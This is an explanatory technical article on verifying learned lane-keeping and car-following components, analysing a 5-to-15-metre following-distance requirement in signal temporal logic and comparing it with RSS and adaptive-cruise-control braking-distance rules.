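# Lane Keeping and Car Following with Learned Components, and the Safe Distance Between Two Vehicles

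## How one car follows another, and where learned components enter

Lane keeping and car following are two functions of driver-assistance systems. A lane-keeping system steers a car to keep it near the middle of its lane. A car-following system, which most drivers know as adaptive cruise control, uses the accelerator and brake to keep the car a suitable distance behind the vehicle in front. That vehicle is the lead vehicle, and the controlled car is the follower (many papers call it the "ego vehicle").

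Early car-following systems had no learned components. *Autonomous Intelligent Cruise Control* (Ioannou and Chien, 1993) describes a car that measures the distance and relative speed of the vehicle in front, then controls its throttle and brake using a formula written by engineers. Many current systems contain a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that engineers set by training it on examples. Nobody writes down the rule the network computes, which makes it harder to check that the following car stays in its lane and keeps a safe distance.

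### The control loop

Lane keeping and car following each run as a loop. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop into four parts. A sensor, such as a camera, produces an image. A perception component turns the image into an estimate of the car's state. A controller turns the estimate into a command, and the car's dynamics turn the command into motion. The motion changes the next image, and the loop repeats a fraction of a second later.

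For lane keeping, the state that matters is mostly two numbers. The cross-track error is the car's sideways distance from the centre of the lane, and the heading error is the angle between the direction of the car and the direction of the lane. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, work through a complete example. A network called LaneNet takes an image of 512 by 256 pixels and marks the pixels that belong to lane lines. Ordinary software fits a curve to those pixels and converts it to a view from above, which gives the cross-track error d and the heading error ψ. A standard formula, the Stanley controller, then sets the steering angle:

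steering angle = ψ + arctan(K·d / v)

Here v is the speed and K is a gain the engineers choose. The first term lines the wheels up with the lane, and the second turns them towards its centre. With a gain of 1 per second, a car that runs parallel to the lane but half a metre off centre steers towards the centre at 2.9 degrees when travelling at 10 m/s, and at half that angle when travelling at 20 m/s. The controller also caps the angle at the largest the steering allows.

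Hsieh and colleagues write one cycle of the control loop as the equation x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(s(x(t), e)))). The sensor s produces an image from the car's state x and the surroundings e (light, road surface, lane markings). The network h computes an estimate from the image, the controller g computes a command from the estimate, and the dynamics f determine the next state from the current state and the command. Engineers know f and g well, but they have no usable formula for s, and h is too large and irregular to understand by inspection.

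Car following has the same structure as lane keeping, but with different inputs and outputs. The Intelligent Driver Model, described on the web page *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*, computes the follower's acceleration from its speed, its distance to the lead vehicle and the difference between the two speeds. The model compares the actual distance with a desired one. In steady traffic, the desired distance is 2 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds, or 17 metres at 10 m/s. It grows when the follower is closing in, and the model brakes harder as the actual distance falls further below the desired one.

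In both loops, the command affects the safety quantity only indirectly, in two steps. Steering changes the car's heading, which changes its sideways position. Braking changes the car's speed, and the difference in speed between the two cars changes the distance between them. A follower closing in at 2 m/s loses 6 metres in three seconds.

### Measuring the distance, and two policies for setting it

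Papers measure the distance between two vehicles in different ways, and do not always make clear which measure they use. The gap runs from the front bumper of the follower to the rear bumper of the lead vehicle. The centre-to-centre distance runs between the reference points of the two vehicles, and exceeds the gap by about one car length. For cars 4.5 metres long, a centre-to-centre distance of 15 metres is a gap of 10.5 metres, and a centre-to-centre distance of 5 metres is a gap of half a metre.

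Time headway is the gap divided by the follower's speed, or the time the follower would take, at its present speed, to reach the lead vehicle's current rear bumper position. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), a gap of 15 metres is a time headway of 1.5 seconds, and a gap of 5 metres is 0.5 seconds. At 30 m/s, 15 metres is only 0.5 seconds. A requirement to stay between 5 and 15 metres apart therefore allows very different headways in town and on a motorway.

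A follower's spacing policy is the rule it uses to choose its distance from the vehicle ahead. *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons* (2017) describes two policies as the most notable in the literature. With a constant-distance policy, the follower aims for the same gap in metres at every speed, while with a constant-time-headway policy it aims for the same gap in seconds, so the distance grows in proportion to speed. Many practical rules, including the Intelligent Driver Model, add a fixed distance of a few metres to the distance given by a time headway. Ioannou and Chien derived a rule of the same form from a worst-case stop, in which the lead vehicle brakes at full force while the follower is still accelerating.

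Keeping a constant distance makes the best use of the road because cars stay close together even at high speed. But in a line of several cars, each follower has to reproduce every change of speed in front of it, and small errors can grow from car to car down the line. Ioannou and Chien call this the slinky effect. A line in which disturbances shrink instead is string stable. Ioannou and Chien proved that their controller cannot avoid the slinky effect at a constant distance when each car measures only the car ahead. The condition for shrinking disturbances then contains a term that basic stability forces to be negative, so slow disturbances always grow. A time headway adds a positive term that can outweigh the negative one.

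Designers who still want short distances usually send followers additional information by radio, for instance from the first vehicle in the line, as *On Constant Distance Spacing Policies for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2019) describes. In *Analysis and experimental validation of decentralized controllers for delayed spacing policies* (2025), a line of cars with a delayed headway policy is string stable only if the headway is at least twice the delay, so using a headway does not guarantee stability by itself.

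### Where a network can sit

Learned components are most commonly used for perception, and a conventional controller acts on their output. In the example above, LaneNet estimates where the car is in its lane, and a formula computes the steering. The network in openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system, instead estimates the sideways distances to the left and right lane lines, and *OpenLKA* (2025) uses those two distances to compute the car's deviation from the lane centre. If the left line is 1.5 metres away and the right line 1.9, the car is 0.2 metres left of centre.

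A network can also estimate the distance to the lead vehicle. Radar measures this distance directly, but with a single camera the network has to infer it from the image. According to *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024), openpilot's vision network supplies both a path to follow and a distance to the lead vehicle, and conventional controllers turn these into steering, throttle and brake commands. Because both outputs come from the same network, a bad image can disturb lane keeping and car following at once.

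In other systems, the network replaces the controller and takes a few numbers as input, whereas a camera network takes hundreds of thousands of pixels. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) trains four such controllers for a simulated car. Their inputs include cross-track error, heading error and speed, and their output is the steering angle. Networks of this kind can be small, which makes it easier to prove properties about them.

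End-to-end designs remove the division by using one network to map the image to the steering command. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) describes the standard method, in which engineers record a human driver and train the network to minimise the mean squared difference between its steering angle and the human's. The network produces no intermediate estimate of cross-track error that an engineer could inspect or compare with the true value.

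### Why a small average error does not settle the matter

Developers usually test a network first on recorded images and report its average error. In this open-loop testing, the network's output does not affect the next image. In closed-loop testing, a car or simulator carries out each command, which affects the next image.

An average hides how long an error lasts. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, work out what a constant steering error does to a car. The error turns the car at a constant rate, so the heading error grows with time and the sideways drift grows with the square of time:

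drift = v²·T²·(steering error) / (2·L)

where T is how long the error lasts and L is the distance between the axles. Their simulated car has 0.668 metres to spare on each side of its lane and travels at 8.9 m/s. A steering error of 0.84 degrees, held for 1.85 seconds, uses all of it. Now suppose that the error has the same size but changes sign at every control step, five times a second. By the same arithmetic the car strays about 7 centimetres in that time. The average size of the error is identical in the two cases. Looking at the worst single image does not help much: when Ghalan and colleagues tried that as their criterion, it rejected networks that drove cleanly.

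If a camera network used for car following overestimates every gap by 3 metres, a controller that aims for 15 metres settles at a true gap of 12. Errors of the same size that scatter evenly around the truth mostly cancel, though they cause some unnecessary braking. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore model sudden jumps, random noise and lasting bias as separate perception errors in car following.

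Errors also change the images that the network receives. The training images come from a human driver who stayed near the middle of the lane. Once an error has moved the car, the camera records the road from positions that are rare or absent in the training data, where the next error is likely to be larger. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LaWanle* for one driving model at simulated junctions. The model's planned path left a one-metre corridor around the human's path in 2 to 3 percent of images taken from the human driver's positions, and in 12 percent of those taken from positions that the model itself had reached.

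The contrast is sharper in their broader comparison, where four models planned turns successfully in 86 to 95 percent of recorded cases but completed only 9 to 68 percent of turns when they drove by themselves. The closed-loop test produced these lower rates even though it used the more lenient rule. Turning at a junction is harder than keeping a lane, and most of the models completed straight stretches, where a drifting car has room to steer back. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a lane-keeping system fails, but they show that a model can score well in an open-loop test and still drive badly.

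Open-loop tests can still be useful. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores. Across seven models, the average distance between planned and human paths had no significant correlation with closed-loop driving scores (a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving). Across eight models, an open-loop score based on collisions, road departures and progress had a correlation of 0.90. Both numbers are rough because there were so few models, but they show that the choice of measure matters. Even a good correlation across models would not establish that a particular model drives well. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), two networks had similar prediction errors on recorded drives, but one completed most of its trials and the other crashed in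 every one.

### Terms for checking the whole loop

Since the loop is what has to be safe, most checking methods work on the loop. They need a precise requirement to start from.

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time, such as "at every moment of the drive, the cross-track error stays below 0.668 metres". The robustness of a recorded run is the margin by which it satisfies the requirement, and is negative if the run violates it. A run whose largest cross-track error is 0.5 metres has a robustness of 0.168 metres, and a run that reaches 0.8 metres has a robustness of −0.132 metres.

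Falsification is a search for conditions under which the system violates its requirement. A program varies conditions such as the starting speed, the weather or the braking of the lead vehicle, runs a simulation, and uses the robustness to choose what to try next. Any violation it finds is a definite failure of the simulated system, but finding none does not prove that the system always meets its requirement.

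Statistical model checking estimates how probable a violation is. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic version, which draws many random simulations and takes the fraction that satisfies the requirement. A standard inequality guarantees that, after 1,000 independent runs, the estimate lies within about 4.3 percentage points of the true probability with 95 percent confidence, whatever is inside the network. The true probability here is that of the simulator, under the chosen scenarios.

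Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state a system can reach from given starting states. Quan, Kim and Chung (2023), in *RNN Controller for Lane-Keeping Systems with Robustness and Safety Verification*, compute such a set for a neural steering controller. If the set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe from all those starting states, provided the model of the car is accurate. If the set contains an unsafe state, the system may still be safe, because the computed set usually includes states the system cannot reach.

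A runtime monitor is a program that checks the system while it drives and raises an alarm when it detects or predicts a violation. This is difficult because, as Mitra and colleagues point out, a car on the road has only its own estimates of the true state, and those estimates may be what is wrong.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a driving system is meant to work safely, such as road type, speed, weather and light. Small changes in the ODD can affect how a system performs. Ghalan and colleagues trained one steering network for a simulated highway and another for a simulated city arterial, both in clear weather only. In fog, the highway network kept the car in its lane, but the arterial network did not.

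## The requirement to stay between 5 and 15 metres apart

The requirement comes from a simulation in *Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications* (Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues, 2023). One car followed another along a road with curves, obstacles and intersections, and the distance between them had to stay between 5 and 15 metres throughout. The researchers used this test case to demonstrate a faster way of running simulations.

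### Where the band comes from

Both cars are BMW X5s in Webots, an open-source robot simulator. Each has a camera facing the road and a target speed of 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s. The lead vehicle steers along a yellow line in the middle of the road and uses a laser scanner to avoid obstacles. The follower has no obstacle avoidance and uses its camera image to find the lead vehicle and estimate the angle and distance to it. It steers by the angle, so it stays on course only if the lead vehicle does, and it brakes or speeds up to hold its distance.

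Yalcinkaya and colleagues describe the cars as having AI-based components for lane keeping and car following, but do not specify whether any of these were trained. In the experiment, the components are image processing and image segmentation (deciding which pixels belong to the lead vehicle).

They also give no reason for choosing 5 or 15 metres. *Towards Fully-Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yalcinkaya, Fremont and Seshia, 2024) briefly summarises the work and restates the requirement, again without a reason. An earlier tutorial from the same research group, *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Seshia, Torfah and colleagues, 2021), describes a simulated car that keeps its lane until a broken-down car is less than 15 metres ahead, and then changes lane. That distance triggers a manoeuvre rather than limiting the following distance, and nothing in either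 work connects the two.

The group's 2026 paper, by Pomalapally and colleagues, extends the 2023 method but tests it on four requirements about speed and steering instead of the band. One forbids the car from nearly stopping more than once, and another forbids it from staying below a slow speed for more than three time steps in a row. The other two require it to complete a fast-slow-fast sequence and to hold a large steering input for three steps. The band was therefore chosen for one experiment, and any explanation of the 5 and 15 metre limits is an inference from how that experiment works.

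### The formula and its robustness

Yalcinkaya and colleagues write the requirement in metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. In STL it is

□ (5 ≤ d ∧ d ≤ 15)

where d is the distance in metres, □ means "at every moment" and ∧ means "and".

To get the robustness, start with the margins. The condition 5 ≤ d has a margin of d − 5, and the condition d ≤ 15 has a margin of 15 − d. Both conditions have to hold, so "and" takes the smaller margin. They have to hold at every moment, so "always" takes the smallest value over the whole run:

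robustness = minimum over time of min(d − 5, 15 − d)

The two margins always add up to 10, so the smaller one is at most 5. It equals 5 only when the cars are exactly 10 metres apart. Here is a run with six measurements:

| Distance d (m) | 10 | 8 | 6.2 | 7 | 13.5 | 15.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d − 5 | 5 | 3 | 1.2 | 2 | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| 15 − d | 5 | 7 | 8.8 | 8 | 1.5 | −0.4 |
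| Smaller margin | 5 | 3 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.4 |

The robustness over the first five measurements is 1.2 metres, which comes from the closest approach. The sixth measurement lowers it to −0.4 metres, and no later measurement can raise it.

The robustness is −1 at both 4 and 16 metres, so being a metre too close counts as much as being a metre too far. Because the distance cannot fall below zero, being too close never gives a robustness below −5, but a follower that loses the lead vehicle and ends up 100 metres behind has a robustness of −85. A falsification program that searches for the lowest robustness would therefore rank falling far behind as a much worse failure than a crash.

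The 2023 experiments do not have this problem, because their starting conditions do not depend on the robustness of earlier runs. For a search that does use robustness, the simplest remedy is to split the band into two requirements and give the lower limit priority. Seshia and colleagues describe how VerifAI, the testing toolkit that the group uses, can search for violations of several requirements with priorities. The falsification experiments in *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) also check separately for a short time headway, a short distance and a crash, and treat the crash as more severe than the short distance.

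### Why a lower limit, and why an upper one

The lower limit of 5 metres leaves room for delays and measurement errors before the cars collide. A follower 5 metres behind and closing in at 2 m/s has 2.5 seconds before contact. Whether 5 metres is enough when the lead vehicle brakes hard depends on the speed of both cars and the size of the measurement errors, which can be large. In one failure that Seshia and colleagues show, a perception system reads a distance of 30 metres as 14.5 metres, an error of 15.5 metres in a system that must keep the gap within a 10-metre range.

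The upper limit is less obvious, since being far behind another car is not dangerous. The most convincing reason for having one is that it excludes a follower that has stopped following. A parked car never comes too close to a car that is driving away from it, so it satisfies any requirement that has only a lower limit. Making the lower limit depend on speed does not help. *Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming* (2021) uses the requirement

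p_l − p_f − h·v_f ≥ 0

where p_l and p_f are the positions of the lead vehicle and the follower, v_f is the follower's speed and h is the time headway. If v_f is zero, the inequality holds for any lead vehicle ahead. With the upper limit of the band, a follower that stops dead 10 metres behind a lead vehicle travelling at 40 km/h is in violation after 0.45 seconds.

Some crashes with other objects also violate the upper limit. In one scenario a wall blocks half of the road, and Yalcinkaya and colleagues note that a car that fails to steer round it can cause a violation. Their formula does not include walls, but if the follower hits the wall and stops while the lead vehicle drives on, the distance soon passes 15 metres.

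This explains why there is an upper limit, but not why it is 15 metres. With a limit of 50 metres, the same follower would still violate the requirement 3.6 seconds after it stopped.

The camera might explain a shorter limit. The follower needs to see the lead vehicle to steer, and the lead vehicle can turn out of view at an intersection. Distance estimates also get worse as the gap grows. If the follower judges distance from the size of the lead vehicle in the image, the error caused by mismeasuring that size by one pixel grows with the square of the distance, so it is nine times as large at 15 metres as at 5. This is a reason to stay close, but 15 metres is not an obvious cut-off, and a camera can see a car much further away.

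Curves provide a more specific reason for the 15-metre limit. A follower that always points straight at the lead vehicle cuts the corner, and it cuts more the further behind it is. On a long curve of radius R, it settles onto a smaller circle of radius √(R² − d²), where d is the distance between the vehicles. If the lead vehicle drives a curve with a radius of 50 metres, a follower 5 metres behind runs 0.25 metres inside the lead vehicle's path, and one 15 metres behind runs 2.3 metres inside it. This matters because the follower cannot avoid obstacles by itself and, as Yalcinkaya and colleagues point out, has to copy the lead vehicle's manoeuvres precisely. Of the candidate reasons, this one best fits a limit as short as 15 metres, although the real steering controller will not follow the idealised geometry exactly.

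Discouraging other drivers from cutting in is a weaker explanation for the 15-metre limit, because a 15-metre gap fits a 4.22-metre car with more than 5 metres to spare at each end, and the 2023 scenarios contain no third car. Vehicles in a platoon have a better reason for a maximum gap, because they drive close together to save road space.

Other researchers disagree about whether falling behind should count as a failure. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) uses only a lower limit: the car must never come closer than x metres to the car in front in at least y percent of cases, with a stated confidence. Its throttle controller aims for a set distance, but this is not part of the safety requirement. The controller in *Funnel cruise control* (2019) regulates the distance only when the follower is within a certain range above the safe distance. Further back, the follower can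 drive at the speed its driver prefers. By contrast, *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling* (2021) makes the maximum distance a hard constraint, along with limits on the speeds of both cars.

A minimum and a maximum gap can also define a type of driving. Foretellix's *Keep long distance and oncoming in path (KLD-L0)*, part of the documentation for a driving-test tool, describes software that searches recorded drives for long-distance following. The software uses a minimum and a maximum time gap to distinguish this from tailgating and ordinary following. Likewise, the 15-metre upper limit makes most sense as part of the definition of following a car.

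### Two meanings of "safety"

Yalcinkaya and colleagues call the whole band a safety specification. In formal verification, a safety property is one for which a finite run is always enough to show a violation. If the distance is 4.9 or 15.1 metres at any moment, the run violates the band whatever happens afterwards. Both limits are therefore safety properties, although only the lower one concerns collisions between the two cars.

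No finite run can violate a requirement that the follower eventually arrives where the lead vehicle is going, because the follower might still arrive later. The upper limit replaces this with a requirement that can be shown to fail with a single measurement, which is useful when judging from simulations of limited length. For co-safety properties, a finite run is enough to show that the system has met the requirement. One example is the fast-slow-fast sequence that Pomalapally and colleagues use, because a car that completes it once has permanently satisfied the requirement.

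The distance requirement is also memoryless, meaning that a program can check it at any moment from the current distance alone. The 2023 method depends on this property. The rule against driving slowly for more than three steps in a row is also a safety property, but it is not memoryless, because the program has to count the slow steps.

The method would also have allowed a limit that grows with the follower's speed, instead of fixed numbers. Such a limit is still memoryless, because the speed is a current measurement too.

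A failure rate for the band therefore combines runs in which the follower got too close with runs in which it fell too far behind. If a follower violates the band in 10 percent of runs, it may have nearly hit the lead vehicle in all of those runs or in none of them. Judging how dangerous the follower is requires separate counts for the two limits.

### Where the distance starts and ends

Yalcinkaya and colleagues define d only as the distance between the cars. They do not specify whether it is measured between the bumpers or the centres of the vehicles, and the choice makes a large difference at the lower limit of 5 metres.

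*A Control Architecture for Provably-Correct Autonomous Driving* (Aasi, Vasile and Belta, 2021) simulates cars that are all 4.22 metres long. It measures distance between the cars' reference points, so two cars in the same lane have collided once the distance falls below 4.22 metres. A centre-to-centre distance of 5 metres therefore leaves a gap of 0.78 metres. A follower closing in at 2 m/s would cover that in 0.39 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for a bumper-to-bumper gap of 5 metres. A BMW X5 is longer than 4.22 metres, so the gap in the 2023 experiment would be even smaller if the distance was measured between centres.

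Aasi and colleagues built a control system whose planning layer treats each car as a single point, to make the calculation fast, and requires the points to be at least 1 metre apart. Two cars in the same lane could meet that requirement while overlapping by more than 3 metres. A second layer therefore simulates each planned movement with the cars' full rectangular outlines and rejects commands that would make them touch. In a test with a stationary car in the lane ahead, the distance between the points stayed above 4.22 metres with these checks. Without them, it fell below 4.22 metres and the cars collided.

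Subtracting one car length corrects for this only on a straight road. At an intersection, when one car has turned and the other has not, the space between them depends on their angles. The 2023 experiment includes left and right turns, so a requirement meant to prevent contact there would have to use the shortest distance between the cars' outlines.

### What a distance leaves out

The limits are the same at every speed. In the Intelligent Driver Model, the desired distance is 2 metres plus the distance travelled in 1.5 seconds. This gives 18.7 metres at 40 km/h, which is above the upper limit, and 2 metres in a stationary queue, which is below the lower one. The desired distance lies within the limits only between 2 and 8.7 m/s, or about 7 and 31 km/h, so a follower can drive normally at other speeds and still fail the requirement.

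*Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling* finds that the distance needed for safety grows as the follower gets faster and as the lead vehicle gets slower. For example, two followers might each be 6 metres behind the lead vehicle, one matching its speed and the other closing in at 5 m/s. The second will hit the lead vehicle in 1.2 seconds if neither car changes speed, yet both followers meet the requirement with 1 metre to spare. The faster follower violates it only 0.2 seconds later, when it is one second from a collision.

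A distance also does not specify direction. A follower 10 metres from the lead vehicle has the largest possible margin even if it is in the next lane, or has overtaken and is now in front. In test drives by Aasi and colleagues, the car safely passed vehicles in a parallel lane at a little over 3.5 metres, a distance that would have meant a collision in its own lane. Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, propose a formal language that can state these relative positions directly. It divides the road into a grid of cells and has operators for front, back, left and right, so a formula can require the lead vehicle to be in the cell ahead at all times. However, it does not represent exact distances in metres.

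Lane keeping needs its own limit because a follower can keep the required distance while cutting corners. On a curve of radius 50 metres, a follower that stays exactly 10 metres behind the lead vehicle and points at it has the highest possible robustness, 5, but runs 1 metre inside the lead vehicle's path. The simulated car that Ghalan and colleagues studied had only 0.668 metres to spare on each side of its lane, so it would have left the lane by doing the same.

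*Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* gives lane keeping a separate requirement, a maximum distance from the centre of the lane. Seshia and colleagues use a similar limit for a taxiing aircraft whose neural network, TaxiNet, estimates cross-track error from camera images. The aircraft has to stay within 1.5 metres of the runway's centreline. In about 4,000 simulations, it violated this limit in 45 percent of cases but left the runway in only 9 percent. Violating this limit, or the 5-metre limit for cars, is a warning that the system is performing badly, and accidents are rarer than violations.

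For a car with 0.668 metres to spare, a combined requirement would be

□ (5 ≤ d ∧ d ≤ 15 ∧ |c| ≤ 0.668)

where c is the cross-track error in metres. This is correct as a yes-or-no test, but its robustness is hard to use. The sideways margin can never exceed 0.668 metres, while the distance margin can be as large as 5. The smaller of the two is nearly always the sideways one, so the result contains almost no information about car following. An engineer can divide each margin by its largest possible value before comparing them, or simply report the two requirements separately.

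### Brief violations and runs that start outside the band

Because the requirement says "always", a single violation fails the whole run. In the run with six measurements, one distance that was 0.4 metres too large turned a pass into a failure. This is too strict for some purposes. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021), the written version of the tutorial, gives an example requirement that allows short deviations, in which the taxiing aircraft's cross-track error should not exceed 2.5 metres for more than 10 time steps.

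The same allowance makes sense for the upper limit of the band, since a follower that drops back to 15.4 metres and then catches up has done no harm. It makes less sense for the lower limit, because a collision takes only a moment. One way to treat the two differently is

□ (d ≥ 5) ∧ □ ◇[0,2] (d ≤ 15)

where ◇[0,2] means "at some moment within the next 2 seconds". The follower may never come closer than 5 metres, but it may exceed 15 metres as long as it is back within 2 seconds. Suppose the measurements in the table are one second apart and a seventh measurement of 14.2 metres follows. Under the original formula the robustness is still −0.4. Under the new one the run passes with a robustness of 0.8, the margin at the seventh measurement.

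The drawback is that the requirement is no longer memoryless. Whether a distance of 15.4 metres leads to a violation depends on what happens in the next 2 seconds, so the 2023 method cannot check the requirement. It is still a safety property, because a violation shows up after a finite time. Pomalapally and colleagues added support for this class of requirement.

Starting positions cause a similar difficulty. If a run begins with the cars 25 metres apart, it violates the band at the first measurement, before the follower has done anything. Yalcinkaya and colleagues drew the starting positions at random. In the first of their two case studies they found no violations on the opening stretch of road, so those runs must have started inside the band. In the second they put a wall or oil barrels on the opening stretch and did find violations there, but they do not specify whether any of those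 runs began outside the band. To test whether a follower can catch up, an engineer can apply the upper limit only after a certain time T:

□ (d ≥ 5) ∧ □[T,∞) (d ≤ 15)

A follower that starts 25 metres behind the lead vehicle and drives 2 m/s faster needs 5 seconds to close the gap to 15 metres, so T must be at least that long. The 5-metre minimum applies from the start, because otherwise a collision in the first few seconds would not count as a violation. On a road with other traffic, the lead vehicle may turn off and leave the follower behind a different car much further ahead, so the follower again needs time to catch up.

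## The distance needed to stop behind a braking car

A car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, which a band of fixed distances does not account for. A braking rule is instead based on an emergency in which the lead vehicle suddenly brakes as hard as it can until it stops. The gap is safe if the follower can react, brake and stop without touching the lead vehicle.

### From a reaction time to a full rule

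A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v stops in v²/(2b) metres, so two cars with the same speed and equally good brakes have the same braking distance. The follower also travels at its original speed during its reaction time, before it starts to brake. It therefore needs a gap equal to its speed times its reaction time. At 10 m/s with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, that is 5 metres, the same as the lower limit of the band.

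If the follower brakes at 4 m/s² and the lead vehicle at 8 m/s², they stop in 12.5 and 6.25 metres, so the follower needs another 6.25 metres of gap. If the follower is also accelerating at 2 m/s² when the lead vehicle brakes, it travels an extra 0.25 metres during the reaction time and reaches 11 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 15.1 metres instead of 12.5, which brings the required gap to 14.1 metres, nearly three times the first answer.

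Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put all of this into one formula. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and called their set of driving rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). For two cars driving in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b) − v_f²/(2·B))

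where

- v_r is the speed of the follower (the rear car) and v_f the speed of the lead vehicle (the front car);
- ρ is the follower's reaction time;
- a is the follower's largest possible acceleration during the reaction time;
- b is the weakest braking the follower may apply afterwards;
- B is the hardest braking by the lead vehicle that the rule covers.

The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then, and the last is the lead vehicle's braking distance. If the lead vehicle is much faster, the sum can be negative, and the formula then gives zero. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measure the gap from the follower's front-most point to the lead vehicle's rear-most point, so the rule does not share the band's ambiguity about whether the gap is measured between bumpers or centres.

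### The fixed band against the braking rule

When both cars travel at the same speed v, the formula with the values above simplifies to v²/16 + 0.75·v + 0.375. The table compares this distance with the distance for the reaction time alone.

| Speed of both cars (m/s) | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 11.1 | 20 | 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaction distance (m) | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 5.6 | 10 | 15 |
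| RSS distance (m) | 2.1 | 5.7 | 10.4 | 14.1 | 16.4 | 40.4 | 79.1 |

The RSS distance reaches 5 metres at about 4.5 m/s (16 km/h) and 15 metres at about 10.4 m/s (38 km/h). Below 4.5 m/s, every distance in the 5 to 15 metre band is more than the follower needs. Between the two speeds, only some distances in the band are safe. At 8 m/s, for example, followers 6 and 12 metres back both meet the requirement, but only the one 12 metres back can stop in time. Above 10.4 m/s, every distance in the band is too short.

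The follower in the 2023 experiment had a target speed of 11.1 m/s. At that speed the rule requires a gap of 16.4 metres, so the follower could not satisfy both the rule and the band. Even the middle of the band is unsafe at the somewhat lower speed of 10 m/s. A follower 10 metres behind has the highest possible robustness, 5, but is 4.1 metres short of the RSS distance. In the worst case it hits the stationary lead vehicle at 5.7 m/s, about 21 km/h.

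A constant time headway does not match the rule either. The RSS distance corresponds to a headway of 1.4 seconds at 10 m/s and 2.6 seconds at 30 m/s. The headway has to grow because the difference between the two braking distances grows with the square of the speed.

The required distance also grows when the lead vehicle is slower than the follower. If the follower travels at 10 m/s and the lead vehicle at 5 m/s, the rule gives 18.8 metres, compared with 14.1 metres when both travel at 10 m/s.

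These numbers are illustrative, and some of them greatly affect the result. If the follower can guarantee braking of 8 m/s² instead of 4, the rule requires 5 metres at 7.5 m/s and does not require 15 metres until 23.5 m/s (85 km/h). *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses values from a United Nations regulation in a similar formula: a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 m/s² by the follower, hardest braking of 7 m/s² by the lead vehicle, and a gap of 2 metres at standstill. If the follower does not accelerate during the reaction time, the formula gives 14.9 metres at 10 m/s.

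Anyone who uses such a rule to judge a simulation should therefore vary the rule's parameters. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) does this for a related measure. It uses all 27 combinations of three values each for the lead vehicle's braking, the reaction time and the follower's braking, and reports only conclusions that do not depend on a single choice of values.

### Why a check at each moment is enough

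The formula covers one emergency stop. To extend the guarantee to a whole drive, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a rule for when the gap becomes too short. During the reaction time, the follower may still accelerate at up to a. After that, it must brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. If it stops while the gap is still too short, it must stay where it is.

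The proof covers the drive one dangerous period at a time. A collision can happen only during such a period, which begins when the gap becomes too short. At that moment, the gap is exactly the RSS distance, which is enough for the follower to react and stop. The period therefore ends without a collision, either with a safe gap or with a stopped car, and the same argument applies to the next period.

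RSS does not forbid a short gap in itself, since another driver can create one by cutting in, but it requires the follower to respond properly. With a requirement like the band's, □ (d ≥ d_min), the follower is in violation as soon as someone cuts in too closely. This simpler requirement is memoryless, whereas a program that checks the full RSS rule has to know how long the gap has been too short. Both can be written formally, and *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, describes work that expresses the assumptions of RSS in STL.

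The argument holds however the follower chooses its speed while the gap is safe. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) points out that RSS treats each vehicle as a black box. A neural network can drive as long as the distance condition holds, and a simple, verified braking program can take over when the condition fails. Proving that a neural controller keeps its distance without this backup is a separate problem.

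### The 2011 proof of adaptive cruise control

Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, had already proved a very similar rule with the help of a computer. They describe each car by its position, speed and acceleration, and let the lead vehicle accelerate or brake however it likes within physical limits. The follower has three options:

- It may always brake, at any rate between b and B.
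- It may choose any acceleration up to a limit A, or any braking up to B, if the gap is large enough.
- If it has stopped, it may stay stopped.

"Large enough" means that

x_f + v_f²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·v_f) < x_l + v_l²/(2B)

where x_f and v_f are the position and speed of the follower, x_l and v_l are those of the lead vehicle, and ε is the longest time before the follower can react. Multiplying out the brackets turns this into the RSS condition with a different notation. With the numbers used above, the follower may choose freely at 10 m/s if the gap is more than 14.1 metres.

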